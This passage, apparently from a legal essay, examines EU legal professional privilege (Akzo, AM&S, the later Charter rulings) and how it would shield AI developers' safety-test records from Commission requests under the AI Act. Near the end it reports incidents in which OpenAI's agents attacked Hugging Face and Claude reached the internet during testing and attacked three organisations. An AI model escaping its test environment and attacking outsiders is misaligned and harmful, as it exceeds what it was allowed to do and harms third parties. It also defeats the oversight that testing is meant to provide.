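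Akzo and the lawyers' groups that supported it objected that in-house lawyers know a business best, and that compliance programmes need confidential advice. The international law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the independence argument almost entirely theoretical. It points out that in-house lawyers often advise against business plans, answer to the same disciplinary bodies as other lawyers, and are not the only lawyers who face economic pressure. This is a good criticism of the Court's reasoning, because a law firm that earns much of its income from one AI developer may find it harder to give unwelcome advice than a senior lawyer on the developer's staff.

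The exclusion gives a safety regulator a practical advantage, because in-house lawyers are the most likely to edit engineers' reports day to day. But lawyers who know that the Commission can read their comments may give them by phone instead, as some American data-breach lawyers do.

### Documents written to get advice

Akzo had also tried to protect a two-page memo from February 2000. In it, the Akcros manager told a superior what he had heard from employees, supposedly so that the company could get outside legal advice under its compliance programme. In 2007 the lower European court accepted that a company's preparatory paper can be privileged even if nobody sends it to a lawyer. But according to the New Law Journal's summary, the company must have written it exclusively to seek legal advice in exercise of the rights of defence.

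The claim of privilege over the memo failed. WilmerHale's *EU Court Clarifies Limits on Legal Privilege in European Commission Investigations* explains that employees had apparently used the papers for internal discussions first, and that forwarding them to outside counsel later did not make them privileged.

The word "exclusively" makes the European test much stricter than the American ones, and close to the sole-purpose rule that Kavanaugh wanted to avoid. A developer that tests a model to decide whether to release it has a business purpose from the start, so the results would almost certainly fail the European test even if outside counsel had ordered them.

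### Later rulings under the Charter

Two tax cases have since widened the protection for outside lawyers. Both rest on Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and communications. In December 2022, in a case brought by the Flemish bar association, the Court of Justice struck down a rule that made some lawyers tell other advisers that those advisers had to report tax schemes. In September 2024 it ruled on the case of a Luxembourg law firm that had refused to give the tax authorities information, requested by Spain, about its work for a client. Luxembourg's law withheld the usual protection from nearly all legal advice on tax, unless the client risked prosecution. According to PwC's *ECJ*, the Court concluded that this infringed the essence of the Article 7 right and that nothing could justify it.

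Neither case required a connection to a pending investigation. *New commentary on EU legal professional privilege*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, concludes that communications no longer need to relate to the rights of defence. If so, a developer's ordinary consultation with an outside lawyer about a model's legal risks would be better protected than *AM&S* alone suggests.

In-house lawyers gained nothing from these rulings, because both cases concerned independent lawyers. Portolano Cavallo's *Court Justice reiterates that attorney-client privilege must be protected under EU law* notes that the 2024 ruling leaves *Akzo* intact. In November 2025, staff in the Commission's competition department proposed keeping the privilege limited to independent lawyers qualified in the EU. Freshfields' *Between Akzo and the Charter* points out that the staff paper is not an official Commission position.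 Van Bael & Bellis (2025), a Brussels law firm, objects that the staff also confined the privilege to investigations, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ruling. In June, Mayer Brown (2026) described reform for in-house lawyers as "some way off".

### What the AI Act makes providers write

The AI Act requires more detailed documents than the American state laws do. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, this documentation must include a detailed description of the provider's evaluations and their results. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious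 incidents without undue delay.

If the 12 failures were evaluation results for such a model, the developer therefore could not lawfully keep them only in a lawyer's file. This requirement resembles the Kentucky rule on incident reports, except that only officials can demand to see the European document. The Act also has a familiar weakness in that it does not require the provider to break down a failure rate by type of conversation.

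The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds further documentation requirements. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, send the AI Office a safety and security model report when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, they must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs. Because the samples must be random, a company's lawyers cannot choose them, though they can edit the description of the results.

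Five random samples could still miss the problem. They would include at least one of the 12 failures only about 27 percent of the time if the engineer's 200 attempts count as one evaluation, compared with about 85 percent if the 40 long conversations count as a separate evaluation. The way a developer groups its tests could therefore matter more than the wording of its report. The Code partly corrects for this, because the AI Office can ask for more samples and signatories must add any that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

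### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Article 91 lets it request the required documentation and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance (quoted in Orrick, 2024). That could include an engineer's first draft or an in-house lawyer's comments. A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider remains responsible for any omissions even when its lawyers respond on its behalf.

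The Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92, for example if the documents are not enough. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lets it ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do.

This reduces the value of keeping a test secret, because the Commission's experts, unlike most private opponents, can run their own tests. They would still have to think of trying long conversations, and they would need the version of the model that the engineer tested.

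The Act's rules on model providers do not expressly allow the kind of surprise search that produced the Akzo emails. When the Commission requests documents, the provider decides which ones are relevant, so the Commission may never learn of a memo that the provider's lawyers have judged irrelevant.

### Confidentiality and the silence on privilege

Article 78 of the Act requires officials and the experts they appoint to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to request only what they strictly need. Unlike privilege, which determines whether officials receive a document at all, Article 78 governs what they may do with it afterwards, so a provider cannot refuse to hand over a test log by calling it confidential.

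The implementing regulation contains the procedural rules for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It has no provision on legal professional privilege or on how to settle disputes about it. Article 9 protects business secrets "or other confidential information" from disclosure to others, and the Commission can require a company to justify each claim and supply a redacted version. That procedure is a little like a privilege log, but it applies to documents the Commission already holds.

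The regulation mentions lawyers mainly in Article 8, which covers access to the Commission's file. A provider facing a fine may normally have a few named outside lawyers and experts read the unredacted file, but they cannot be its employees. This distrust of in-house lawyers resembles that in *Akzo*, though the rule here is meant to keep other companies' secrets from the provider.

The competition cases therefore apply to the AI Act only by analogy. The analogy is strong, because the regulation in *AM&S* also did not mention privilege, and the Court still found one in the rights of defence. In *Akzo* it described those rights as fundamental in every proceeding that can lead to a fine. A court would very probably protect an outside lawyer's advice in an AI case. It would probably deny that protection to in-house lawyers' advice, but a developer could argue that the Charter rulings justify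 reconsidering the exclusion, or that safety engineers need more continuous legal advice than a sales department.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute could come from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or from a similar incident at Anthropic, which disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened proceedings.

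Nothing published so far indicates whether either company withheld material as privileged. The question could arise before formal proceedings begin, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers before then. By analogy with *AM&S*, privilege would probably protect advice that the companies took from independent European lawyers after the incidents, but not their in-house lawyers' notes on what went wrong.

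The Act's exemption for research may give the companies a better defence than privilege. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission may have no right to the test records, whoever wrote them. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk.

### One safety file for two legal systems

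A developer that sells the same model in America and Europe has good reason to keep one safety file. The same papers would have quite different status in the two places:

| Document in the file | American federal court | Commission investigation, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test log | Usually available to an opponent | Available |
| Engineer's memo asking an in-house lawyer for legal advice | Probably privileged | Available |
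| In-house lawyer's comments on a draft report | Possibly privileged; judges disagree | Available |
| Advice from an American firm with no EU-qualified lawyers | Privileged | Probably available |
| Advice from an independent EU-qualified lawyer | Privileged | Protected |
| Documentation and model report sent to the AI Office | Not privileged | The provider must supply it |

The obvious response for developers is to move sensitive analysis to outside counsel. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) advises AI companies to label potentially privileged correspondence with legal advisers, and warns that authorities could request multiple drafts from every stage of development. If an outside lawyer is qualified in the EU, privilege could protect her opinion on the developer's liability and a memo written only to obtain it. It could also protect her comments on a draft safety report, to the extent that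 they are legal advice. Because privilege excludes in-house lawyers, developers may therefore move some of the editing to a law firm, where the Commission cannot see it.

Moving the work would not protect the test log, the required documentation or a report that engineers also used to decide on the release. It also would not protect the engineers' first draft if they wrote it for the AI Office or for their managers. The Commission could ask for that draft and compare it with the final version, much as Kang ordered for Meta's slides.

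Disclosure in Europe could then weaken a claim of privilege in America. Suppose the developer gives the Commission the engineer's memo to the in-house lawyer because European law offers no ground for refusing, and someone suing in California asks for the same memo. Since most American courts reject selective waiver, the result would probably depend on whether the disclosure was voluntary. *Pacific Pictures* shows that even a disclosure under subpoena can count as voluntary. The developer would have a much better argument if it had objected in writing and produced the memo only under threat of a fine.

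American legislation does little to preserve privilege in documents given to the Commission. Congress protected banks that give privileged papers to foreign banking authorities, but no similar statute covers AI developers. The federal evidence rule that limits how far a waiver spreads to related documents applies only to disclosures in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, so it does not cover disclosures to the Commission. Article 78 binds European officials, so it would not stop an American judge from ordering the developer to produce its own copy.

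A developer might lose the privilege in America even if it gave the Commission nothing. American courts sometimes apply foreign law to communications that took place abroad. In 2013 a federal judge in New York ordered Bank of China to hand over some internal legal communications because Chinese law governed them and recognised no comparable privilege. An opponent could make the same argument about messages between a developer's engineers and its in-house lawyers in Europe. That argument would be harder to win because some member states, such as Ireland, recognise privilege for in-house lawyers under their own law. The outcome might depend on which European office the engineer had written to.
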